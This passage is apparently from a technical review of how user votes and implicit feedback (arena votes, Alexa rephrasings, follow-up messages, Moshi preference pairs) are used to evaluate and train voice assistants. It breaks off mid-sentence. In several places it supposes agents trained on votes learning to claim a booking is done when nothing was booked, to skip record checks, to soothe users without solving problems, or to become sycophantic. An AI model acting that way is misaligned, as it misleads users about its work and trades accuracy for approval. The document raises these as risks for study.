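Hone and Graham (2000) began work on a replacement in *Towards a tool for the Subjective Assessment of Speech System Interfaces (SASSI)*. SASSI has 34 items covering six factors thought to shape people's attitudes (Brunel University, *A Tool for the Subjective Assessment of Speech System Interfaces (SASSI)*). This line of research is also concerned with habitability, which Hone and Baber (2001), in *Designing habitable dialogues for speech-based interaction with computers*, define as the match between the language people use and the language the system can accept. A language model accepts almost any wording, but its users may still not know what it can do for them.

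These measures have been slow to gain validation. Larsen (2003), in *Assessment of spoken dialogue system usability*, found that researchers mostly put them together ad hoc and rarely validated them, and that this was true of PARADISE's too. Hone (2014), in *Usability measurement for speech systems*, was still calling for a joint effort to fully validate SASSI. Because voice systems had no standard measure, *Validation of system usability scale as a usability metric* tested a general software questionnaire on Amazon and Google smart speakers. *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2026) still notes a lack of standardisation.

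Separate scores for each question would also be more useful for training than a total. Hajdinjak and Mihelič found that different events predicted the answers to different questions. In their first experiment, nothing in the logs predicted whether callers said they would use the system regularly, which is the question closest to retention.

### PARADISE and a language model

*Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) reports that researchers now use PARADISE much less, because more sophisticated chatbots are too complex for it. Kappa can't be calculated without a list of correct details, which an open-ended conversation doesn't have. In *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) applied PARADISE to a language model, but the conversations were typed and about code. They had programmers ask GitHub's Copilot whether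 a health-records program met the requirements of a US privacy law.

The programmers mostly agreed with Copilot's answers, rating them 3.3 out of 4 on average, but experts did not. On a measure where 1 is perfect, Copilot scored 0.38 for judging whether the program met a requirement and 0.20 for finding the relevant code. When asked about procedures for creating passwords, Copilot pointed to code for resetting them, and the participant strongly agreed with the answer.

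In 32 of these conversations, satisfaction fell with longer responses (−0.58) and with the number of turns in which Copilot supplied information (−0.49), and it rose when Copilot took the initiative (0.42). The researchers take the second result to mean that users dislike having information dumped on them, but the number of such turns was almost identical to the length of the conversation, so users may have been tired of a long exchange. The researchers started with 21 possible predictors, which is a lot for 32 conversations. Task success was the last one they removed from the formula (p = 0.134), and it might have stayed in with a larger sample.

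The dislike of long responses probably holds for voice assistants built on language models, since Cho and colleagues' listeners said the same about long spoken answers. The gap between satisfaction and success may hold too, and recent votes on live voice agents allow a more direct check. Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues advise against training on their formula because they expect it would make wrong answers more convincing but no less common.

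## Votes after live calls: preferred voice agents and successful ones

In August 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, began publishing both which voice agent people preferred and how often each agent did what the caller had asked, based on the same live calls. A voice agent is a voice system that can also take actions, such as booking an appointment. The agent people liked best failed about a quarter of its tasks, while an older one they liked less failed about a tenth. ELVIS's callers had only reported whether they believed the task was done, so this comparison is a more direct check on whether people prefer the agents that complete their tasks.

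### How a round works

In an example round from Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Overview*, the participant plays Joanne Mitchell, a new dental patient who wants a check-up on Tuesday at 9:30 or, if that time is taken, on the earliest free morning. The participant calls two agents in turn, without knowing which company made either, and both agents play the receptionist. After the second call, the participant says which conversation was better, with no option to choose a tie.

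The participants are paid and screened. In 15 of the 35 scenarios, the agent has to act through software tools, for example by booking a slot or ordering two pizzas and a side for under $45. In the other 20, it only answers questions from information it already has, such as a pool's Sunday hours.

According to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, two AI judges assess the calls that require an action. One reads the transcript and excludes calls in which the caller abandoned the task or changed it too much. The other compares the caller's final request with a log of the agent's actions. The agent succeeds only if it made the right booking or order, with the right details and nothing extra. It can still succeed after a failed attempt, and the judge tolerates a misspelt name but not a wrong date. The measure doesn't cover what the agent tells the caller or the 20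 scenarios that require no action, so an agent isn't marked down for giving the wrong pool hours.

### Elo scores

The votes become Elo scores, a rating system borrowed from chess. The difference between two scores gives the expected chance that people will prefer A to B:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

*S2S-Arena* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a test of expressive speech, uses the chess version, in which scores change after every contest. Each system starts at 1,000, and each contest changes its score by 32 times the difference between the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the expected result. A system therefore gains few points for an expected win and loses many for an unexpected loss.

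Artificial Analysis instead fits the Bradley–Terry formula to all the votes at once and fixes the score of OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 at 1,000. The resulting Elo scores are Bradley–Terry rewards on a different scale, where a reward gap of 1 equals about 174 Elo points.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live led Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* at launch, with 1,046 points on its "Minimal" setting, which limits how much it reasons before speaking. OpenAI's GPT Realtime, from August 2025, scored 944. The 102-point gap means people would be expected to prefer Gemini 64 per cent of the time. Each score has a margin of error of about 30 points either way, so the true figure is probably between 59 and 69 per cent.

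### Preference and success compared

The launch figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026). The later figures are from early December and come from Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*.

| System | Elo, August | Task success, August | Elo, December | Task success, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (Minimal) | 1,046 | 74.6% | 1,078 | 74.1% |
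| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 1,000 | 85.1% | 1,000 | 87.9% |
| GPT Realtime (August 2025) | 944 | 89.4% | 968 | 90.0% |
| Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 (High) | 908 | 94.7% | not listed | not listed |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | not listed | not listed | 1,063 | 94.6% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | not listed | not listed | 1,062 | 94.8% |

The main figures don't show whether voters overlooked Gemini's failures, because the Elo scores cover all 35 scenarios and task success covers only the 15 with actions. Suppose each scenario comes up equally often, the two systems fail independently, and participants always vote for the successful agent when only one succeeds. Gemini could still win 64 per cent of all votes by winning 70 per cent of those in which success made no difference. If participants never noticed a failure, it would need to win 64 per cent of those votes. Both rates are possible. Artificial Analysis also calculates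 separate Elo scores for scenarios with actions, which make a fairer comparison, but the best evidence would be the votes from rounds in which exactly one agent succeeded.

Artificial Analysis notes that some calls can sound as though the agent completed the request even when the necessary action failed. In the dental example, the agent might cheerfully read back "Tuesday at 9:30" without having booked anything. It is instructed to be honest about errors, but if it did this, Joanne would hear the same words as if the booking had gone through.

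How much callers liked a voice agent was only weakly related to whether it completed its tasks. Across the 21 systems in the launch table, the correlation between preference and success was about 0.28. Among the 25 systems with both scores in December, it was 0.47, but much of that came from one Alibaba model that callers disliked and that completed fewer than a third of its tasks. Without that model, the correlations fall to 0.19 at launch and 0.27 in December.

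The newest systems show that a voice agent can be both preferred and successful. Gemini 3.8 Live and Grok Voice 3.0 complete about 95 per cent of their tasks and are about 15 Elo points behind the leader, which gives the leader an expected win rate of only 52 per cent against either of them. Grok Voice 3.0, released in October (Riley, *Grok Voice 3.0 from SpaceXSI outscores OpenAI and Google*, 2026), has almost the same success rate as the earlier Grok model in the table but a much higher Elo score.

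Part of that rise comes from the scale, which fixes GPT-Realtime-1.5 at 1,000. When that model does worse against its rivals, their scores go up. This is why every other system with a score in both months gained points, including GPT Realtime.

### What a reward model would learn from these votes

A reward model that had to reproduce the August result would score Gemini's calls about 0.59 higher than GPT Realtime's on average, since 102/174 is 0.59. If it received only the audio or a transcript, it would have the same weakness as ELVIS's formula, and could score a call where the agent just says "You're all booked" as highly as one where it actually made the booking.

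Developers could combine the votes with a check on what the agent did, as Artificial Analysis does in its overall index. The index converts each Elo score into the share of votes the system would be expected to win against one rated 800. Using the August scores, that share is about 80 per cent for Gemini and 70 per cent for GPT Realtime. The index gives this preference score and task success equal weight, and also includes two automated tests. On preference and task success alone, GPT Realtime leads Gemini by 79.5 to 77.5. Gemini would lead if preference made up more than about 58 per cent of that combined score.

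Averaging, though, lets an agent make up for failed tasks by being pleasant. A stricter method would treat any successful call as better than a failed one, and make preference pairs from callers' votes only when both agents completed the task, for example when both booked the appointment.

Artificial Analysis uses its votes to rank systems, but other companies already offer similar judgements for training. Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* describes a benchmark based on more than a million human ratings, including 48,000 of speech-to-speech models. It also advertises the platform behind the benchmark as a way to generate preference data and improve models with reinforcement learning.

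Success can be harder to define outside a test. Riley reports that Grok Voice answers about 20,000 customer calls a day for the internet provider Starlink, and that its developer says roughly 70 per cent end without a human stepping in. These calls are easy to count, but they could include some where the caller gave up. A dental booking can be checked against the correct database entry, but a complaint about slow internet may not be resolved until the connection improves.

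### What went with winning votes

Artificial Analysis reviewed conversations and found that the most popular systems tended to respond quickly, sound natural and produce fewer odd noises. These observations are about whole systems, so they don't show how much each quality contributed to the votes.

Delay is the easiest of them to measure. At launch, Elo scores were generally higher for models with a shorter time to first audio. Gemini took 0.96 seconds and scored 1,046, GPT-Realtime-2 (High) took 1.14 seconds and scored 914, and Alibaba's Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus took 1.54 seconds and scored 699. But the 0.18-second difference between the first two is unlikely to explain most of their 132-point gap.

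The delays also come from a separate test, in which the models answer recorded logic puzzles, and a system that reasons at length about a puzzle may answer a question about pool hours much faster. This could explain why Gemini 3.1 Flash Live on its "High" setting took 2.99 seconds on the puzzles but scored 1,063 with callers in December. Gemini 4 Live had the shortest delay of any system with an Elo score, at 0.39 seconds, but scored only 949. Across the 25 systems, the correlation between delay and preference was about −0.12, or −0.42 without the 2.99-second outlier. Callers probably do prefer faster replies, but to measure how much each second of delay lowers a score, researchers would have to vary the delay of a single system.

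A preference for speed could also make calls less successful. Looking up a record takes time, and a typical caller can notice a pause much more easily than a skipped database search. An agent trained on votes might therefore learn to answer before checking the record, or not to check it at all.

Expressive speech may have a similar effect. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, ByteDance's Doubao beat GPT-4o-realtime 71 per cent of the time. The researchers judged Doubao less knowledgeable but attributed some of its wins to colloquial, expressive delivery. Most of that test measures control of tone, pace or emotion, so Doubao deserved credit for its delivery. The votes in the main ranking also came from an AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had agreed with people on 83 per cent of an earlier set of comparisons.

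### Votes from users' own conversations

Participants in the Speech Agent Arena act out needs they don't have, such as seeing a dentist. Voice Showdown, which the data company Scale AI launched in March 2026, collects votes from people who are already talking to an AI model for their own purposes. They use ChatLab, an app with models from several companies. The app gets a second model's answer to fewer than 5 per cent of spoken requests and asks the user to choose between the two answers or rate both good or both bad. Users read the answers in one version and hear them in the other.

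VentureBeat reports two incentives for users: access to the models is free, and after a vote the app moves the user to the chosen model for the rest of the conversation. (Scale's technical report says only that a comparison simulates such a switch.) A careless vote could therefore leave someone with a model they don't like, which is a good reason to vote honestly. But users are choosing a model to talk to for the next few minutes, and a model can be pleasant to talk to without being accurate.

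Gu, Gosai and Siegel (2026) say in their announcement, *Voice Showdown*, that 81 per cent of requests are conversational or open-ended, and that most have no verifiable answer. The technical report, *Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026), classes 40 per cent as chitchat, 33 per cent as "open QA" and 8 per cent as brainstorming, which add up to the same 81 per cent. But "open QA" usually means questions that a model answers from its own knowledge, and many of those do have right answers. Without that category, the share falls to 48 per cent. This is still large, but the 81 per cent figure overstates how many requests have no verifiable answer.

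Scale removes some of the influences on votes that the Speech Agent Arena leaves in. Both answers start at the same time, so a faster model has no advantage. This makes the comparison fairer, but a reward model fitted to these votes would learn nothing about the value of a quick reply. The model the user was already talking to gets a different voice so the user can't recognise it, and both voices in a comparison have the same gender.

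However, users can vote partly on what they read, because they have to hear only three seconds of each answer and a transcript appears alongside the audio. Gosai and colleagues found that users favoured longer, more detailed answers in both versions, and that Grok Voice gained 69 Elo points when they adjusted for length and formatting, almost entirely because of the adjustment for length. Some voters may have seen that an answer was thorough without listening to all of it. In Cho and colleagues' survey, by contrast, listeners often marked answers down for being too long. Developers who want to know how long a spoken answer should be would do better to trust people who had to listen to the whole answer.

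The two arenas also rank OpenAI's models differently. In the Speech Agent Arena, GPT-Realtime-1.5 beat GPT Realtime by 56 points at launch. In Voice Showdown, it was 42 points behind and came last of the six speech-to-speech models. Gosai and colleagues attribute this to Voice Showdown's requests, over a third of which are in languages other than English, and which often include background noise. When people spoke another language, GPT-Realtime-1.5 answered in English about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for GPT Realtime. A reward model would learn different things from the two sets of votes, so a developer should collect votes from the kind of people who will use the product.

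The 42-point Elo gap between these two models implies that the older one should win 56 per cent of the time, but it won about three-quarters of their direct comparisons. Elo scoring gives each system one overall strength, which can't reproduce the result of every pairing. The 64 per cent for Gemini against GPT Realtime is likewise a prediction based on votes across the whole field, not a count of their direct contests.

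### How far the choice of voice shifts votes

A model in Voice Showdown can speak in several voices, and Scale tested 52 combinations of model and voice across both versions. Gu and colleagues report that the best voice for one unnamed model had a win rate 30 percentage points higher than the worst.

If the two voices won 65 and 35 per cent of their comparisons, they would differ by about 215 Elo points. The first and last of the six speech-to-speech models were 140 points apart. So for this model, changing the voice could matter more than replacing the best system with the worst. This model is presumably the most extreme case, and chance tends to exaggerate extremes, but both voices used the same underlying model.

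This could mislead training if developers don't record which voice each person heard. If a model gives cautious answers in an unpopular voice and confident ones in a popular voice, a text model trained on the votes could learn to be more confident, even though voters only objected to the sound. Developers can avoid this by varying the voices at random and adjusting for them. Scale combines a model's voices into a single score, which is reasonable for ranking but would hide the cause of a vote in training data.

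Gu and colleagues found that the best voices lost mainly because the model had misheard the user or given an incomplete answer. Users also blamed content more often later in a conversation, for 23 per cent of losses in comparisons on the first turn and 43 per cent from the eleventh turn on. Votes on opening replies alone would therefore understate how much content matters.

### Spoken questions and written answers

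An earlier project, Talk Arena, shows how much people's votes depend on the words. In *Mind the Gap*, Li, Held and colleagues (2025) paid 484 people in the United States to speak requests and choose between two written answers. They collected 7,500 votes on six systems. Five took in speech directly, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The sixth used OpenAI's Whisper to transcribe the speech and Llama 3, a small text model from Meta, to answer, and people preferred it to the other five.

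The chain did well because most requests didn't depend on how people said them. In a sample of 100 recordings, half asked for knowledge, as in "What is galaxy?", and a transcript keeps most of the meaning of such questions. Of 100 voters' explanations that the researchers read, 31 mentioned the level of detail, 24 helpfulness and only 11 accuracy. Some voters may have assumed that both answers were accurate, or had no way of knowing.

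Talk Arena's result is weaker evidence about spoken answers because people read the models' replies. Li and colleagues point out that this probably put models designed to talk, such as GPT-4o, at a disadvantage. In the Speech Agent Arena, where callers heard everything, the best of three chains ranked fifth out of 21 at launch, and the others ranked 12th and 19th. A chain can therefore compete in live calls but no longer has an obvious advantage.

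Li and colleagues also checked whether benchmarks could replace the votes. They ran the models on 20 speech benchmarks, covering skills such as transcription and recognising sarcasm or a speaker's accent. No single benchmark closely matched the votes, and a statistical model combining them explained 30 per cent of the variation in preferences. Accounting for which systems were being compared raised that to 99 per cent, so people cared about differences between the systems that the benchmarks missed, such as writing style. The best predictor was a test of guessing a speaker's age, but every model did worse than chance on it, so the connection is probably a coincidence. These estimates are rough because there were only six systems, but they give developers little reason to replace the votes with benchmarks.

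### Why such votes are still worth collecting

Callers benefit from quick replies and a natural voice. A caller who waits two seconds after every sentence has a worse call even if the booking goes through, and some people will hang up before it does. If two agents both book the right appointment, callers' votes are a sensible way to choose between them. For chitchat or brainstorming, votes may be the only evidence available, since a log of actions can't show whether a conversation was enjoyable or an idea useful.

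Voters are also good judges of whether a system understood them, because they know what they said. One Voice Showdown user mentioned an interview with "Quest Management" and got information about risk management. When another spoke a Nigerian language, GPT-Realtime-1.5 mistook it for incoherence and recommended mental health support. Gu and colleagues argue that existing voice benchmarks largely miss such failures because most use synthetic speech and few are multilingual. Listeners are worse at noticing factual errors, and they can't tell from the call whether a database entry is missing. A developer could therefore put considerable trust in a vote against an agent that misheard the caller, and much less in a vote for one that said the appointment was booked.

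## Alexa: learning from rephrased and interrupted requests

Unlike people who vote in an arena, most people who talk to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, aren't thinking about giving feedback. They just want to hear a song or turn off a light, so Amazon inferred their opinion from what they did next. If someone repeated a request in different words, Alexa had probably got it wrong, and the second wording often showed what the person had meant. By 2019, Amazon was using these second attempts from millions of customers to correct other people's requests automatically. They turned out to be a good guide to whether Alexa had understood a request, but they are much less useful for judging whether its answer was true.

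### How one person's second try fixes another's first

In *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (2019), Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues divided three months of anonymised Alexa logs into sessions, with no more than 45 seconds between one request and the next. Alexa's software had already converted each request into an interpretation, such as "play music, album name: Despicable Me", so requests with different wording but the same meaning could count as one.

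The researchers then counted a session as a failure if the user ended it by telling Alexa to stop, or gave up after Alexa couldn't handle the request. They counted every other session as a success.

Together, the sessions form a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next step depends only on the current one. Each step leads from one interpretation to another, or to success or failure. For any starting request, the chain gives the probability that a session will end successfully at each possible rewording. If that probability is higher for a rewording than for the original request on its own, Alexa uses the rewording from then on.

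The researchers illustrate this with three sessions in which people want the album *Despicable Me*. In the version given in *A Self-Learning Framework for Large-Scale Conversational AI Systems*, a later overview of Amazon's work by Liu, Guo and colleagues, the first request comes through as "stickable me". One user tries twice and gives up. The other two try "play songs from stickable me" and "play the album stickable me", and then both succeed with "play despicable me".

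The logs therefore contain four steps from the "stickable me" interpretation: one back to itself, one to failure and one to each of the two intermediate wordings. Each has a probability of 1/4. Both intermediate wordings led to "despicable me", which always succeeded. If x is the chance that a session starting with "stickable me" ends successfully at "despicable me", then:

x = ¼x + ¼ + ¼, so x = 2/3

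"Stickable me" never succeeded on its own, so its score is 0, and Alexa would replace it. (The real system required more users and sessions before it accepted a rewrite.) Alexa makes the change without asking, because Ponnusamy and colleagues thought a confirmation question would itself annoy users.

In a live test lasting over two weeks, rewriting reduced defects, Amazon's term for turns that leave the user dissatisfied, by more than 30 per cent. Annotators judged 93.4 per cent of 5,679 rewrites to be accurate. Three months after the launch, rewrites that had significantly improved users' experience outnumbered those that had made it significantly worse by 11.8 to 1.

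These gains apply only to the requests that Alexa rewrote. Liu, Guo and colleagues report that Amazon's rewriting methods later changed about 5 per cent of Alexa's traffic and reduced defects on the affected requests by an average of 18 per cent. Software also counted the defects, so the figures depend on how well it detected dissatisfied users.

### When users settle for something else

One of the bad rewrites turned "play carter five by lil wayne" into "play carter four by lil wayne". Ponnusamy and colleagues explain that people may have asked for something similar while the original was unavailable. They didn't complain when they got it, so the sessions counted as successes. Another bad rewrite turned "play swaggy playlist" into "shuffle my songs", because users whose specific requests kept failing eventually made a vague one. The chain can't distinguish users who are correcting a request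 from users who are settling for a different one.

The journal version, *Feedback-based self-learning in large-scale conversational AI agents* (Ponnusamy, Roshan Ghias and colleagues, 2021), describes a check that runs every four hours and removes rewrites with significantly more defects than the original wording. For example, once *Carter V* becomes available, the original request starts to succeed and the check should remove the rewrite. Rare requests take longer to produce enough evidence, so a second check predicts their defect rates from similar requests. Annotators agreed with 74 per cent of the second check's removals that they reviewed, but it caught only about 13 per cent of the bad rewrites.

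A rewrite that suits most people can also be wrong for others. Amazon later added an index for each user, since "play imagine" may mean John Lennon's song to one person and Ariana Grande's to another.

Rewriting also changes the data Alexa learns from. Once Alexa substitutes *Carter IV*, the logs show how people react to that album, but not what the original request would have produced. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (2022) warns that ignoring this effect harms later training. In the experiments that Liu, Guo and colleagues describe, Alexa left a random 2 per cent of eligible requests unchanged, which provided a comparison unaffected by rewriting.

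### Labelling turns as satisfying or defective

Amazon also used this kind of feedback to retrain the software that interprets requests. *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2020) lists signs of dissatisfaction that include interruptions (barge-ins), cancelled or abandoned conversations, rephrasing, and phrases such as "I said". When a user rephrased a failed request and the second attempt seemed to work, the researchers treated the software's interpretation of the second attempt as the correct interpretation of the first.

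Experts then reviewed 2,000 requests that the old and retrained systems had interpreted differently. They preferred the new interpretation 367 times and the old one 196 times, and most of the rest were ties. That is a net improvement, but the ratio of about 1.9 to 1 is much lower than the 11.8 to 1 for rewrites.

A label of "defective" doesn't show what went wrong. When annotators examined a sample of defects, they attributed 30 per cent to speech recognition, 14 per cent to misinterpretation and 25 per cent to a bad response to a correctly understood request. They couldn't determine the cause of the other 31 per cent.

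In *Large-scale Hybrid Approach for Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Agents*, Park, Yuan and colleagues (2020) compared annotators' labels with users' own opinions by having Alexa ask some users, "Did I answer your question?" Among 4,729 yes-or-no replies, users and annotators agreed 97.4 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.79.

This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because nearly everyone said yes. The two figures imply that chance alone would produce about 88 per cent agreement, as it would if users and annotators each gave positive ratings about 93 per cent of the time. A program that labelled every turn as satisfying would then match users' answers about 93 per cent of the time. The researchers point out that Alexa had no chance to ask people who had interrupted it and told it to stop, and these were the people most likely to say no.

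Finding the dissatisfied users was harder. A model trained only on annotators' labels identified 47 per cent of unsatisfying turns. Adding users' replies, and a second model trained to predict them, raised the share to 60 per cent. About one in five of the turns that the combined system flagged as unsatisfying was actually satisfying. In *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations* (2020), Bodigutla, Tiwari and colleagues predicted users' ratings of whole conversations with a correlation of up to 0.70, which accounts for about half of the variation.

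Liu, Guo and colleagues describe a later system, the feedback interpreter, which uses the surrounding conversation to classify each turn as defective or not. On a sample of 20,000 turns, the system estimated that rewriting had cut defects by 19.8 per cent, while annotators' labels put the reduction at 17.1 per cent. These totals are close, but the system and the annotators could still have disagreed about many individual turns. The two estimates differed most for requests about video and general knowledge, where annotators often had to search the web to judge the answer.

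### What an interruption, a repeat or silence can mean

Before asking why a user interrupted, a developer has to establish that the user did interrupt. *Duplex Conversation* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) examined calls to Alibaba's automated customer service, which used a simple rule to detect interruptions. Only 11 per cent of the detected interruptions were real. The others included background noise, echoes of the system's own voice, and callers saying hello or showing that they were listening. Lin and colleagues trained a better detector. A version that used only the transcript found 43 per cent of real interruptions, while the full version, which also used the audio, found 86 per cent.

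People barge in for several reasons. *SpokenUS* (2026) simulates users of voice systems who interrupt to correct an error, to ask about something they didn't understand, or to move on because they have heard enough, as ELVIS's callers probably did. If developers treated every barge-in as a complaint, they would penalise a system for putting the answer first, because people can interrupt as soon as they have heard it.

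Amazon researchers rejected interruptions as a signal of which jokes Alexa's users liked, because jokes are short and people have to hear the end to know whether they are funny. *What Do You Mean I'm Funny?* (Mottini and Roy Chowdhury, 2019) instead counted a joke as a success if the user asked for another within five minutes or, in a separate version, came back for one the next day. A repeated request, which suggests failure when someone wants a song, therefore suggests success when someone wants a joke. It's ambiguous even for jokes, since the user may be hoping that the next one will be better.

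Rephrasing is a stronger sign of trouble. *An Efficient Self-Learning Framework For Interactive Spoken Dialog Systems* (2024) found it in about 15 per cent of the interactions it analysed and used the rephrasings to improve speech recognition directly. But a second request on the same subject may be a new question. Someone who asks about the weather in San Diego and then in Los Angeles may be correcting a misheard city or planning a trip to both.

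Silence is the hardest response to interpret. Park, Yuan and colleagues found that most users who ignored Alexa's question had been satisfied, according to annotators. Someone whose light has just gone off has no reason to keep talking, but someone who has tried and failed three times to get the right song may also say nothing and reach for their phone.

For chatbots, researchers have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same behaviour. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) suggests that if a person leaves after a reply, it was probably poor. This makes some sense when the purpose is to keep talking, although the person may have left for an unrelated reason. If a voice assistant both controls the lights and makes conversation, its developers can't interpret the end of every interaction the same way.

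### Why commands work better than facts

If Alexa plays the wrong song, the user usually knows within seconds. They also know which song they wanted, so their next request is likely to contain the correction. Someone who asks a factual question usually doesn't know the answer, so they can object only if it sounds wrong. In an example from Park, Li and colleagues, a user asked about the weather at Mission Beach, and Alexa replied that there weren't any missions near Long Beach, California. The user tried again with "San Diego". If Alexa had given the forecast for the wrong beach without naming it, the user might have accepted it.

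The method can still help with factual questions when Alexa has trouble understanding them. In one of Liu, Guo and colleagues' examples, Alexa learns to change "Who sang Staring to Sun?" to "Who sang Staring at the Sun?" Park, Li and colleagues' retrained system also improved most in the general knowledge category, with 77 wins and 25 losses. But the experts judged whether the system had interpreted the question correctly, so these results don't show whether the answers were true.

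The Markov chain could make factual answers worse. Suppose 100 people ask when a bridge opened, and Alexa says it doesn't know. Half give up. The other half rephrase the question and hear a confident but wrong date. Of these 50 people, 20 per cent object and the other 40 leave believing the date. The new wording scores 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and the original scores 0, so Alexa starts replacing the original wording with the new one. Of the next 100 people who ask the original question, 80 leave believing the wrong date. The recorded defect rate for that question falls from 100 to 20 per cent, so the check that removes bad rewrites would keep this one.

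Amazon's papers don't report how often this happened, and the company could have blocked such rewrites in other ways. The risk comes from defining success as the absence of failure, because an honest "I don't know" then counts as worse than a false answer the user believes. The IWM experiments suggest that people often believe false answers.

Some commands are also hard for users to check. A person who asks for an alarm at 6:15 and gets one at 6:50 may not find out until morning. Park, Yuan and colleagues suggest defining success separately for each kind of task. A song request might count as successful after 30 seconds of playback, and a ticket booking if the user doesn't cancel it within five minutes. These tests rely on more than the user's silence, but a ticket for the wrong day would still count as a success if the user didn't notice the mistake in time.

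### Tone of voice, and who agreed to its use

A transcript of an irritated "I said the *kitchen* light" loses the user's tone and emphasis. According to Liu, Guo and colleagues, Microsoft's assistant Cortana used acoustic signals, such as slower speech, to help predict whether users were satisfied. Amazon's system also made some use of sound. In one example, a user says "it will" so quickly that Alexa transcribes the song title "It Will Rain" as "evil rain", and the user then repeats the request with more emphasis. A model that takes in the audio can attribute the mistake to the speech recogniser, and the recording can become a training example. This uses the user's speech to locate an error rather than using their mood as a reward.

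*Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) comes closer to training on tone itself. It studied people teaching software agents by giving feedback or demonstrating a task. The teachers' prosody (features such as pitch, loudness and rhythm) was more pronounced when their feedback was negative, and it correlated with measures of how well the agent should do. Early experiments suggested that agents could learn from fewer examples if they used prosody.

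Those people were deliberately teaching, but at home someone may raise their voice because the kettle is boiling, or speak slowly because they are using a second language. A model rewarded when users sound calm could also learn to soothe them without fixing their problem.

Liu, Guo and colleagues note that privacy rules may also limit manual transcription to recordings from users who have consented, and that those users may not represent everyone else. They argue that automatic feedback reduces the privacy problem because annotators no longer have to review the conversations. Park, Li and colleagues make a similar argument.

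Automation means fewer strangers hear the recordings, but users may still not have agreed to let a company train on their behaviour. Training on tone is more sensitive because a voice can help identify a person and may reveal distress or illness, even if the company removes names from the transcript. A smart speaker in a living room can also record guests and children who never accepted the company's terms. Asking for separate permission to use tone would be fairer, but it would bring back the problem of unrepresentative volunteers.

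### Training text models on follow-up messages

Recent research applies the same idea to written chats, where users often explain what was wrong. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own ability to understand a complaint. In one example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and objects. The researchers show the model the objection and calculate how likely it would now be to write each word of its original answer. Training then makes each word less likely if the objection lowered its probability, and more likely if the objection raised it. The method needs no preference pairs or reward model.

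Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations. On AlpacaEval, which compares answers and adjusts for length, one model's win rate rose from 37.9 to 46.1 per cent, and the others gained between 0.9 and 2.6 points. The score of the model that gained most fell from 9.0 to 7.8 per cent on a test of difficult maths and coding requests. They report that the method is robust to irrelevant follow-ups, which makes sense, because an unrelated message should do little to change the model's answer.

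This result is more encouraging than those of a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, who called such feedback noisy. Part of their difficulty was identifying the feedback. When GPT-4o-mini labelled every user turn in whole conversations, it found only 36 per cent of the turns that contained feedback, and 39 per cent of the turns it flagged contained none. Training on what the complaints said helped on a test with short questions but not on one with longer, more complex questions. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the labelling step, which may explain some of the improvement, but the two teams also used different models and tests. Kleine Buening and colleagues also took their conversations from a curated collection, which may have been cleaner than ordinary logs.

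Neither approach removes the ambiguity that Amazon faced. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which uses a person's past chats to tailor answers to them, assumes that replies tend to improve after feedback. It acknowledges that a follow-up may simply move the task forward or reflect a change in the user's goals. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, their method maximises the reward of the user in the conversation. If that user wrongly insists that a correct answer is false, the method could train the model to agree. This would be sycophancy, or telling users what they like to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

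Using the method for voice would also require a record of what the user heard. If someone interrupts a 60-word answer after 20 words, their objection can't be about the other 40. *SpokenUS* cuts the assistant's reply at the point of interruption in its simulated conversations. Developers who train on real conversations would need to do the same, or they could penalise a model for words the user never heard.

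## Moshi: preference pairs made from live conversations

The developers of Moshi, an open full-duplex model from the Paris laboratory Kyutai, could record what each user said and heard, timed to the word. In *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*, Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025) used such records to make more than 150,000 preference pairs, most of them about when Moshi spoke. The model trained on these pairs answered more questions correctly and handled unsafe requests better, but it also talked much more. Another AI model picked out most of the bad replies and wrote better ones, so the preferences weren't the users' own.

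### From a conversation to a preference pair

Moshi divides time into 80-millisecond frames. In each frame it takes in the user's audio and produces eight audio tokens (small units of sound) and one text token. The text token is either a piece of a word Moshi is saying or padding, which keeps the text aligned with the audio and fills the silences. The text stream therefore contains Moshi's timing as well as its words.

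The researchers let the public talk to Moshi about anything, asking only that they not share personal or sensitive information. They transcribed the conversations using OpenAI's Whisper, with a timestamp for every word, and then deleted the users' audio for privacy. Mistral Large 2, a text model, scored each of Moshi's replies from 0 to 4 on seven criteria: helpfulness, safety, accuracy, following instructions, tone, interrupting the user and failing to answer. Because language models aren't reliable with timestamps, the researchers also used ordinary software to detect interruptions and long silences.

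The researchers used the first flagged reply in a conversation, and sometimes one later reply, as the rejected half of a pair. If the content was the problem, Mistral wrote a better reply, changing as little as possible where the original could be saved. If Moshi had interrupted, it waited in the preferred version until the user had finished. If Moshi had stayed silent, Mistral wrote an answer, and the silence was the rejected version. Text-to-speech software then recreated the user's side, with each word at its original time, and spoke the new replies in Moshi's voice.

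For training, Wu and colleagues used a length-normalised form of DPO, which divides the usual reward by the length of the reply:

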